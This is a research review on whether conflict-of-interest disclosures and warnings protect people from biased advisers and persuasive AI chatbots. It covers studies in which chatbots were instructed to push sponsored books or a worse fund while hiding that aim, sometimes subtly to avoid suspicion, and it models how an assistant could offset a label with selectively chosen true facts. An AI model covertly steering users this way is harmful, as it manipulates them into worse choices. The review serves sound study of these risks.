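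In an investment game in *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), participants learned from other people's results, and selection neglect did more damage when those other people were more sophisticated. A likely reason is that good investors avoid bad projects, so the results participants see look better than the average project. An assistant with more facts to choose from has the same effect, as the earlier calculations showed.

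People are also too trusting when others withhold information. If everyone reasoned perfectly, receivers would assume the worst about anything withheld, so senders would reveal everything. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this prediction in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

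When people misjudge what silence means even slightly, others can gain by hiding information from them. In the earlier dishwasher example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If shoppers assume that a machine with no published score would get 40, retailers that know this will hide every score below 40. The hidden scores then average 20, so shoppers overrate these machines by an average of 20 points.

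### Why knowing about a bias does not remove it

People's estimates shift toward numbers they know to be worthless, an effect called anchoring. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment that tested whether warnings weaken this effect. He and Don Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. Before answering, each student saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. One notice warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, and another warned of someone who wanted a low one. A third, imitating the vague disclosures common in industry, said that the person "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another". A fourth said that the figure was random.

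The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the choice of notice made no detectable difference. An intent disclosure, which names the direction of the bias, worked no better than a general warning. But each combination of suggestion and notice had only about 14 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Cain also recounts a mock trial in which the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $15 million to $50 million in one version and $50 million to $150 million in another. The judge instructed jurors that lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. The median award was $15 million in the first version and $50 million in the second.

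People may also misunderstand what they are correcting for. According to Cain, most people think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption, whereas research suggests the bias is more often unintentional. So someone who considers her adviser honest will see little to correct. Many patients accept that payments influence doctors in general, but few can imagine their own doctor being influenced.

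People can even take a disclosure as a sign of honesty. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when advisers also had to say that the law required them to disclose their conflict. A label on an AI assistant could likewise say briefly that the law requires the disclosure, so that users don't see it as evidence of the operator's honesty.

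### The coin-jar experiment

In the studies so far, the source of the evidence stayed the same whether or not people received a warning. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) let human advisers respond to the disclosure as well. They divided 147 students into estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars, and advisers, who suggested values to the estimators. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine it closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30.

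An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error, and nothing for an error of more than $5. Some advisers earned money on the same terms, and their estimators knew this. The other advisers earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. In one version, the estimators did not know about this conflict. In the other, a note in large bold type below the advice stated that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was.

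| Average per jar | Shared interest | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Error compared with the true value | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Error compared with the impartial advisers' estimates | $3.41 | $4.52 | $6.20 |
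| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Conflicted advisers suggested values $3.32 above their private estimates when the estimator did not know about the conflict, and $7.10 above when the estimator did. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, but estimators discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more. With disclosure, estimators earned 21% less and advisers 24% more. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the changes in earnings narrowly missed significance.

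The results are harder to interpret because the jars held $18.16 on average, almost exactly the average guess in the disclosed condition. People tend to underestimate coins in a jar, so the inflated advice happened to push the average guess toward the truth. Individual guesses were still less accurate because they were more scattered. To allow for the general underestimation, the researchers also measured errors against what impartial advisers thought the jars were worth. By that measure, the changes in both sides' earnings were significant.

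A second experiment avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Its 261 participants had detailed information about each house, each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisers inflated their private estimates by about $31,000 without disclosure and $52,000 with it. This time the warned estimators discounted the advice significantly more, by about $26,000 instead of $11,000, but not enough to offset the extra inflation. They earned $0.87 per house, while estimators who did not know about the conflict earned $1.37.

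Feedback on the true values did not help in either experiment, though participants received it for only two or three rounds. Cain expects disclosure to work better for experienced repeat customers, such as institutional investors, who know how far to discount.

### Do advisers always exaggerate more?

Advisers may inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect, or because the warning eases their conscience. Loewenstein, Cain and Moore call the second reaction moral licensing and found some support for it in a later experiment. Loewenstein and colleagues report that participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone if a disclosure came before the biased advice.

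Some later experiments found that disclosure did not increase exaggeration. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) asked advisers how they expected people to react to their advice. The advisers expected disclosure to change little, and they considered deception no more acceptable with disclosure than without it. Deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. This is evidence against moral licensing, but it is compatible with the strategic explanation, because advisers who expect little discounting have little reason to exaggerate to offset it.

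In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated the estimators' half of the coin-jar experiment online, using photographs of jars and advice generated from the original averages. Participants' errors, measured against the impartial advisers' estimates, averaged $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one. The result confirms that people discount too little when disclosure comes with more inflated advice, but it provides no new evidence that disclosure makes advisers inflate their advice.

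Robertson also had some participants guess without advice, and their guesses were off by $11.65 on average. He calculated that this was more than four times the experts' error, but that ratio is too high because he took the experts' error from their average estimate, in which guesses above and below the true value partly cancel out. His main argument does not depend on the exact ratio. If a client knows much less than her adviser, rejecting biased advice leaves her with a poor guess of her own. Disclosure is more useful when the adviser has little real expertise, which Robertson suggests is true of stockbrokers picking shares. A shopper asking a capable AI about an unfamiliar product is closer to the client who knows little.

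### When refusing feels like an accusation

Disclosure can also make a client less comfortable saying no. In Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's prize-draw experiment, described in the first section, disclosure put people under more pressure to follow bad advice, and more of them followed it. Each draw was the roll of a die, and in a pilot test about 92% of people preferred the better die, whose prizes were worth more than twice as much on average.

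The researchers suggest that people feel pressure to follow the advice because they fear implying that the adviser is corrupt, and because they are reluctant to seem unhelpful once both people know what the adviser wants, much as a passer-by may find it hard to refuse someone who asks for money. In a follow-up, people were far less likely to follow the bad advice when an outside source told them about the conflict without the adviser knowing, which suggests that they were not acting out of real concern for the adviser. Choosing in private or after a cooling-off period also helped.

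In another study, participants imagined being patients and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. When the doctor disclosed that he would gain financially from it, they trusted him less and were less inclined to consult him again. They also felt more uncomfortable turning down the recommendation.

### Disclosure that changes the adviser

Disclosure can help even when clients discount an adviser's bias too little, because the adviser may give up a conflict of interest to avoid having to reveal it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on health and safety disclosures which found that any benefits came more from changes by the organisations that had to disclose than from changes by the public.

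*Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises three studies of American laws on disclosing drug companies' payments to doctors, and the evidence is mixed. After Massachusetts introduced a disclosure law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. If the law had only stopped doctors favouring their sponsors' brands, generic prescriptions should have held steady or risen, so it is unclear whether patients got better treatment. The federal disclosure law of 2012 had little effect on the average payment, but companies began paying more money to fewer doctors. In states that published the payments, the amounts fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more.

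Publicity may therefore deter people with a small stake but not those with a large one. Cain adds that some advisers will spend heavily to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure duty while keeping the underlying interest.

### How disclosing a bias can reduce information

Disclosure can do harm even if nobody makes a mistake. *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) shows that when nobody can verify an expert's claims and the client does not know the expert's bias, forcing the expert to reveal that bias can reduce how much useful information reaches the client.

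Suppose that an assistant on a comparison website has a dishwasher's score, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, but can only call the machine "good" or "poor". Half of such assistants earn a commission on this machine and aim for the shopper to overestimate its score by 30 points, while the other half earn a commission on a rival machine and aim for a 30-point underestimate.

If the shopper doesn't know which kind she has, the two words carry some information:

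1. The favourable assistant says "good" whenever the score is above 20. The hostile one does so only when it is above 80.
2. After "good", the shopper should therefore estimate a score of 66, and after "poor", 34.
3. Neither assistant gains by changing its answers. For example, if the score is 10, the favourable assistant wants her to estimate 40, and "poor" gets her closer to that than "good" does.

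Now suppose she learns from a label that she has the favourable assistant. If she expected it to keep to its rule, "poor" would mean a score below 20, and she would estimate 10. But an assistant aiming for an estimate of 40 would then say "good", because she would estimate 60, which is closer to 40 than 10 is. The same problem arises wherever the line between the two words is drawn, so the assistant calls every machine good and she learns nothing from it. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) rises from 24 points to 29.

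While the shopper was unsure of the assistant's bias, a verdict of "poor" did not completely discredit a machine, because a hostile assistant might have given it. A favourable assistant could therefore call a bad machine "poor". Once the label revealed the bias, the assistant lost this reason to be partly honest. A label could not have this effect on a retailer's own website, because shoppers already know which way the retailer is biased. The risk is greater with a general chatbot that has many possible sponsors.

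Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, found a similar effect when the client can verify whatever the expert shows. In their model, disclosure backfires if the bias is fairly small and the expert is unlikely to have any information. It does more harm when the client is more uncertain about the nature of the conflict. This qualifies the earlier case for intent disclosure, which assumed that the sender has the evidence, because an assistant often lacks it.

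### What carries over to AI assistants

Selection neglect and anchoring are errors readers make when they weigh evidence, so they probably persist when the source is an AI. Findings about how advisers react to disclosure are harder to apply to AI, because the adviser is now a model together with the company that instructs it.

Even if a model feels no guilt, disclosure may relieve the guilt of the people who write its instructions. A product team could decide that a more aggressive sales pitch is fair once users have been warned. Researchers could also test whether the model itself gives more slanted answers when its system prompt says that users will see a warning, with everything else kept the same.

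Strategic exaggeration seems likely to carry over to AI assistants, and it does not require lying. In the dishwasher example, four favourable facts with a likelihood ratio of 2 each took a naive shopper to odds of 16 to 1. Suppose a label led her to treat each ratio as 1.41 (the square root of 2), so the four facts took her only to 4 to 1. An assistant with hundreds of reviews to draw on could easily bring her back to 16 to 1 by showing eight favourable facts instead of four.

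A retailer could adapt to the label without anyone planning it, because comparing sales under different prompts would show what works best with the label in place. The students in the coin-jar experiment had six rounds to work out how to respond to disclosure, while a large retailer could learn from thousands of conversations a day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment ruled out such adaptation, so it measured only how users respond to a label before the sender has adjusted to it.

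Social pressure is probably weaker with an AI assistant than with a human adviser. A shopper can close the window without offending anyone. She also usually chooses in private and can take time over it, both of which reduced compliance with human advisers. The wording of the disclosure may still matter. A banner from the website resembles the outside source in the dice experiments, whereas an assistant that says "I earn a commission if you choose this one" is more like the adviser who disclosed in person, especially if it has been friendly throughout the conversation.

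## Warnings before political conversations with an AI

Human advisers change their advice when they have to disclose a conflict of interest, and clients may feel awkward about rejecting that advice. Experiments with human advisers therefore can't show how much a warning alone protects someone talking to a chatbot. In cleaner tests, researchers have had chatbots argue for one side of a political issue, varied only the notice people saw beforehand, and measured how far their opinions moved.

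*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), a paper from consumer research, described how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. A shopper who knows that salespeople earn commission can be on her guard, but this knowledge doesn't help her if she fails to recognise a sales pitch. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore expected a disclosure to work only if it revealed an intention that people had not already noticed.

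### Earlier research on forewarning

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, in which researchers warned people that they would soon receive an argument against their views. In the 17 studies that measured opinions after the argument, warned people agreed with it less than unwarned people did, by an average of 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). That would be about 10 points on the 0–100 scale in the British chatbot experiment. The arguments still had some effect. In seven studies with a comparison group that received neither a warning nor an argument, warned people ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the argument's position than the comparison group.

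The content of the warning made little difference. Warnings that revealed only an intention to persuade reduced agreement by 0.45 standard deviations, and those that gave only the topic and the side reduced it by 0.42. Whether people had a reason and a chance to think mattered more. Six studies compared high and low stakes, for example by telling students that a new university policy would start either soon or in several years. Warnings reduced agreement by 0.92 standard deviations when the stakes were high and by 0.01 when they were low. In three studies where people did an unrelated task between the warning and the argument, the warning had no detectable effect.

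Wood and Quinn concluded that warned people resist by thinking of objections and of reasons for what they already believe. This differs from discounting, because someone defending her opinion may resist a fair summary as firmly as a slanted one.

Before people received the argument, warnings had the opposite effect. In 20 studies, warned people moved toward the position they expected to hear, especially if they expected it from an expert. When researchers then cancelled the message, the difference between warned and unwarned people largely disappeared. Wood and Quinn suggest that agreeing early saves people from feeling gullible later. In the chatbot experiments, researchers asked for opinions before the warning and again after the chat, so they could not mistake this early agreement for an effect of the conversation on people's resistance.

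### Labels that only identify an AI

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers had corrected the factual errors, so the messages could mislead only through their choice of facts and words. One group was told that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, another that a policy expert had written it, and a third was not told who wrote it.

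The messages moved support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. Most people believed the labels, including 95% of those who saw the AI label. But the AI label changed this effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0).

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an identity label based on the logic of Article 50 of the EU AI Act in live conversations with GPT-5.6 Terra. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. After the researchers adjusted for people's initial opinions, the difference was 0.06 points.

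A small or noisy study can find no significant difference even when there is a real effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as negligible. The data ruled out the label raising or lowering persuasion by 3.7 points or more. The test in effect checks whether a 90% confidence interval lies within the chosen limits, and theirs ran from −2.0 to 2.1. The label might still have reduced persuasion by two points, about a sixth of the total, but it could not plausibly have halved it.

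The label was unlikely to have a larger effect, because 98% of the people who didn't see it already knew they were talking to an AI. Even if it had made the other 2% immune to persuasion, the average shift would have fallen by only about 0.25 points.

That explanation doesn't cover the American study, where the label did tell many people something new. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, and 39% thought a person had. A likely reason the label had no effect is that people who know an AI wrote a message still don't know what the sender wanted or left out. The word "expert" may also have added authority that offset any distrust.

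Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversations. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another dubious belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed they were talking to an "expert". The conversations weakened the beliefs about equally in both groups.

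AI labels looked more effective in earlier research, partly because many studies asked people to rate a message or its source instead of measuring whether their opinions changed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes one study in which people rated an adviser as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

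Knowing that they are talking to an AI can matter when people would otherwise think it was a person. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points among people who knew it was a chatbot and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the two groups were no longer strictly random samples, although the excluded people had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed.

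Labels also reduced belief in AI-generated images on social media, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded the event, so labeling an image as AI-generated removes most of its value as evidence. But a fact about housing costs is true whoever selected it, so an identity label is much more informative about a fake photograph than about a chatbot's selection of facts.

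### Revealing the chatbot's instructions

The intent disclosure in the British experiment used the same card as the identity label but added the chatbot's goal and instructions. People who saw it shifted by 6.3 points. After adjustment, their shift was 6.8 points smaller than with no notice (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2).

This result is especially relevant to strategic selection because the chatbot relied mainly on true claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an automated procedure to check 12,681 of its factual claims against web sources, and the procedure rated 95.7% as accurate. Warned people could therefore resist the chatbot without detecting a false claim.

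They seem to have resisted by arguing back. On a seven-point scale, they reported about half a point more counterarguing than people who saw only the identity label. In their messages, 15.5% used an explicit phrase of disagreement, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of people who saw no notice. They did not become detectably angrier than people with the identity label. They also did not end their conversations early, sending an average of 3.4 messages compared with 3.0 among people who saw no notice. This resembles the defence that Wood and Quinn described, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing after measuring opinions, so they cannot show that it caused the smaller shift.

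The older research also suggests that warnings work best when people have a personal stake in the topic. The British participants rated their issue's importance at only about 43 out of 100 on average, so an intent disclosure may work even on topics that people don't care deeply about. However, the researchers chose issues on which earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade. The disclosure had an estimated protective effect on all 60 issues, but the statistical method pulls each issue's estimate toward the average, which may make the issues look more alike than they are.

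The disclosure revealed the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal all at once, so it is unclear which part worked. The instruction to hide the goal may have alarmed people more than the goal did. If so, a retailer that discloses only "we have set this assistant to sell you this dishwasher" should expect a smaller effect, because it does not admit to concealing anything.

Only 79% of the people who saw the disclosure recalled it correctly at the end. If the disclosure had no effect on the others, it cut the shift by about 8.6 points among those who recalled it. Assuming these people were otherwise typical, the chatbot still moved them by over four points, about a third of the usual amount. Better design could make more people remember such a notice, but this estimate suggests the chatbot would still influence them.

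### A general warning about selective evidence

Orchinik and Rand tested a notice that any chatbot could carry, because it does not mention a particular sender or goal. The notice is much stronger than "This assistant may be biased." It warns that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they make honest mistakes, and that they "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". It also warns that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

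In the first of two studies, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The measure combined four opinion questions with a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some saw an extra paragraph saying that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE", or to disagree, with the question.

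The table shows how each disclosure changed the movement toward the sender's position, compared with no notice.

| Experiment | Disclosure | Change in the shift (points out of 100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Identity label | +0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Identity label | +0.1 | −2.4 to 2.5 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Identity label, goal and instructions | −6.8 | −9.2 to −4.4 |
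| Orchinik and Rand, first study | General warning | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
| Orchinik and Rand, second study | General warning | −3.2 | −6.5 to 0.04 |
| Orchinik and Rand, second study | General warning and direction | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.1 |

Neither team compared all three kinds of disclosure. The intent disclosure had the largest effect in points, but this doesn't prove that quoting a chatbot's instructions works better than a general warning. The British and American experiments used different chatbots, issues and measures, and the British researchers had deliberately picked issues on which there was a lot of persuasion for a disclosure to prevent.

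Orchinik and Rand pooled their results and estimated that warnings cut the shift by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. They also estimated a pooled reduction of 2.1 points, which is only a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The two proportions can differ because each figure is a separate weighted average across topics and studies, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The evidence that warnings reduced the shift is therefore stronger than the evidence that they halved it.

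The design could also make the percentage too low. The chatbot argued against each person's first answer, or in a random direction if that answer was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them, and the measure counts this drift as movement toward the chatbot. Suppose that 2 points of an 8-point shift are drift. A warning that reduces the shift to 4 points has then removed two-thirds of the chatbot's effect (4 of 6 points), although the measured reduction is only half. The drift does not bias the difference in points between people with and without a warning, because it affects both groups equally.

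Telling people the direction of the bias had no detectable benefit beyond that of the general warning. This null result is much weaker than the one for identity labels, because Orchinik and Rand did not run an equivalence test on it. Their figures imply that adding the direction could have changed the shift by about three points either way, a range that includes an extra benefit as large as that of the general warning.

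The extra paragraph also had little to add in this task. A chatbot that argues for new limits on imports shows its side in the first reply, so a user who has read the general warning can work out the direction herself. The finding that stating the direction adds little may therefore not apply to product recommendations from a general chatbot, whose sponsors are harder to guess.

### What a smaller shift leaves open

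In all these chatbot experiments, people read the notice just before a single conversation. In the studies that Wood and Quinn pooled, people also received the warning no more than 15 minutes before the argument, and a brief distraction removed its effect. These results provide little evidence about a notice that users see once when they open an account, or a banner they have already seen above a hundred chats. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect of their disclosure may weaken as people get used to it.

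The experiments also required British participants to complete at least two rounds of conversation and American participants at least three. Outside an experiment, some people would close the window after reading that a chatbot would try to change their minds. This would protect them completely from a slanted chatbot, but they would also miss any useful information it offered.

Orchinik and Rand found that their warning reduced trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the warning did not simply make people distrust AI. However, people can still trust AI in general and dismiss a sound answer, and neither the British nor the American experiments could measure discernment because they did not include a fair chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a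 warning about bias made accurate corrections less persuasive.

Whether a smaller shift is an improvement depends on how far the full evidence should have moved people. For example, a British participant might move 12.6 points without a notice and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. If the full evidence supported no movement, the disclosure would halve her error. If it supported a move of 12 points in the chatbot's direction, the disclosure would increase her error from 0.6 points to 5.7. The disclosure would reduce her error only if the evidence supported a move of less than about 9.5 points in that direction. For many policies, people disagree about what the evidence supports, because those who accept the same facts may want different things.

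One of the American questions, whether illegal immigration increases the crime rate, was mostly factual. The chatbot argued for this claim with people who doubted it and against it with people who believed it. It was therefore pushing at least one group toward the position that the full evidence supports, whatever that position is. If the warning reduced the chatbot's influence on both groups equally, it protected some people from being misled but kept others from correcting a mistake.

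## Warnings in shopping, investing and writing

In three studies from 2026, disclosure had little or no detectable effect on people who were choosing a book, picking an investment fund or writing an essay. Warnings cut the influence of political chatbots by roughly half, but most people already know some arguments about politics, while shoppers and investors often ask about products they know nothing about.

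### Choosing a book

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, which they would then receive. The software randomly chose one in five of the displayed books to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot that showed them five books at a time and ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

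The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions. In one version, it listed the sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally. In another, it pushed the sponsored book hard and hid this from participants. In a third, it pushed just as hard, but participants received an intent disclosure that identified the exact products: they read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books. In the last version, the chatbot pushed subtly to avoid raising suspicion.

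Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
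| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtly persuasive chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. This difference was not statistically significant. With 404 people in one group and 400 in the other, the standard error of the difference is roughly:

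√(0.612 × 0.388 ÷ 404 + 0.555 × 0.445 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 1 point to a reduction of about 12.5 points, and the researchers' own regression gives almost the same interval. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible.

The instruction to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points compared with the neutral chatbot. The best estimate is that the warning removed 5.7 points, a sixth of this effect, though it may have removed over a third. It is very unlikely to have removed half, as the political warnings did, because that would have required a 17-point drop. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a difference of about 10 points, but reliably detecting a difference of 5.7 would take nearly 1,200 people per group. They also ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one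 in February, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Even with the warning and labels, 60% of participants said they had noticed no bias. The survey asked about bias in the chatbot's recommendations, and some of these participants may have seen the labels but not considered openly labelled sponsorship to be bias. Those who did report bias were usually right about which books the chatbot favoured (87% accuracy). Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments, but the survey did not ask about this. The experiment therefore can't show whether people overlooked the disclosure or saw it and failed to discount what the chatbot said.

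A label on one book also does little to counter how the chatbot describes the other four. The persuasive chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. It often attached caveats to the unsponsored books or made them sound dull. Sponsored books sold best in the conversations where the chatbot did this most, but this is a correlation, as the researchers did not vary the tactics. A shopper who sees the label has a reason to distrust the praise for the sponsored book, but she may not realise that the chatbot has undersold the rest.

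The experiment also provides some evidence on whether a model exaggerates more when told that users will see a disclosure. In the labelled version, the chatbot was told in its system prompt that sponsored books would carry a label, and it used much the same tactics as before. The main change was that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Retailers have little reason to fear a rule that requires such labels. The openly labelled chatbot sold sponsored books to 55.5% of participants, while the one that hid its aim by being subtle sold them to 40.7%. If these were its only options, a retailer would earn more by accepting the label and having the chatbot promote the books forcefully.

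It is less clear whether the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the others. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the exchange again. In the labelled group, 23 of the 155 people who had kept their book took the money this time. They had already seen a warning and labels, so they apparently learned something new from the fuller explanation. But most people kept their book, and choosing it had cost them nothing.

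### Choosing a fund that is always worse

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed a choice with a right answer. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six rounds and decided how much to put into an index fund every round. She then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

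For someone who invests x units per round, the final value of each fund is:

- Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × index growth
- Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × index growth

Index growth is the same for both funds, so the better fund depends only on x. At 100 units, the first two terms come to 89.2 for Fund A and 91.2 for Fund B. At 45 units, they come to 39.1 and 37.8. Fund A is better up to 66 units and Fund B from 67, whatever happens to the index. Economists say the better fund dominates the other, because whatever their attitude to risk, no investor would have reason to choose the worse one.

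Investors could discuss the choice with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had randomly instructed to promote one of the funds. When they asked the same model neutrally, it identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 test cases. The researchers presented the chatbot to some investors as a neutral AI adviser and to others as their bank's adviser. Investors in the bank group learned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose, but not how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. In other groups, human advisers earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund, and investors received the same kind of disclosure.

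| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Amateur human adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional human adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Disclosing the bank's interest didn't weaken the chatbot's effect in either direction.

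An investor who knew that the bank profited from one of the funds, but not which one, had no reason to treat the recommendation itself as evidence. If she had ignored it and compared the fees herself, she would have done about as well as someone without advice, whichever fund the chatbot promoted. But the share of good choices differed by 55 percentage points depending on which fund the bank's chatbot promoted, and by 53 points depending on which one the neutral chatbot promoted.

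When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the disclosure raised good choices by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 9. That interval excludes the rise of nearly 15 points needed to halve the damage. However, the chatbot's apparent provider changed along with the disclosure. Some investors may have trusted a bank's adviser more because they expected it to know about funds, which could have hidden some of the distrust that the disclosure caused.

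Investors also had little money at stake. If the index grew at its average rate, someone who invested everything would have earned about £2.54 from the better fund and about 6 pence less from the worse one. The average loss from choosing the worse fund never exceeded 9 pence, however much people invested. Wood and Quinn's review found that warnings worked much better when people had more to lose, so real savers might pay closer attention to a bank's own interests. But small differences in fees also look unimportant in real life, and they can add up to a large loss over several decades.

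Good judgement did not protect investors either. Those who had put at least 67 units per round into the fund tended to know more about finance, and 87.7% of them chose correctly without advice. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, this share fell to 47.9%. Some of them may have been right only because they followed the common rule of picking the fund with the lower management fee, a rule that is easy to argue someone out of.

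Greubel and colleagues conclude that regulators should also control what advisers may recommend. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that give investment advice to act in the client's best interests. It also bans them from rewarding staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. The researchers want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product. Under a US rule called Regulation Best Interest, brokers cannot meet their duties to retail customers through disclosure alone.

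They also propose a simple screen. A firm should not recommend a product that offers the same benefits as another but never pays more and sometimes pays less, unless it documents a reason specific to the client. This would work for funds that track the same index, but few choices are so clear-cut. A noisy dishwasher may have a better warranty, and no screen can determine whether a shopper cares more about the noise or the warranty.

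Complaints would be a poor substitute for such checks. Investors rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The researchers suggest using unusually low ratings to trigger an audit, but most customers who receive bad advice would probably still be fairly satisfied.

### Writing with a biased assistant

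An AI writing assistant can influence people without addressing them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), participants wrote a social media post with the help of a model that favoured one side of an issue. Their posts and their answers in a later survey supported that side more often than those of people who wrote alone. Participants who took plenty of time were also affected, so the effort saved by accepting suggestions does not fully explain the effect.

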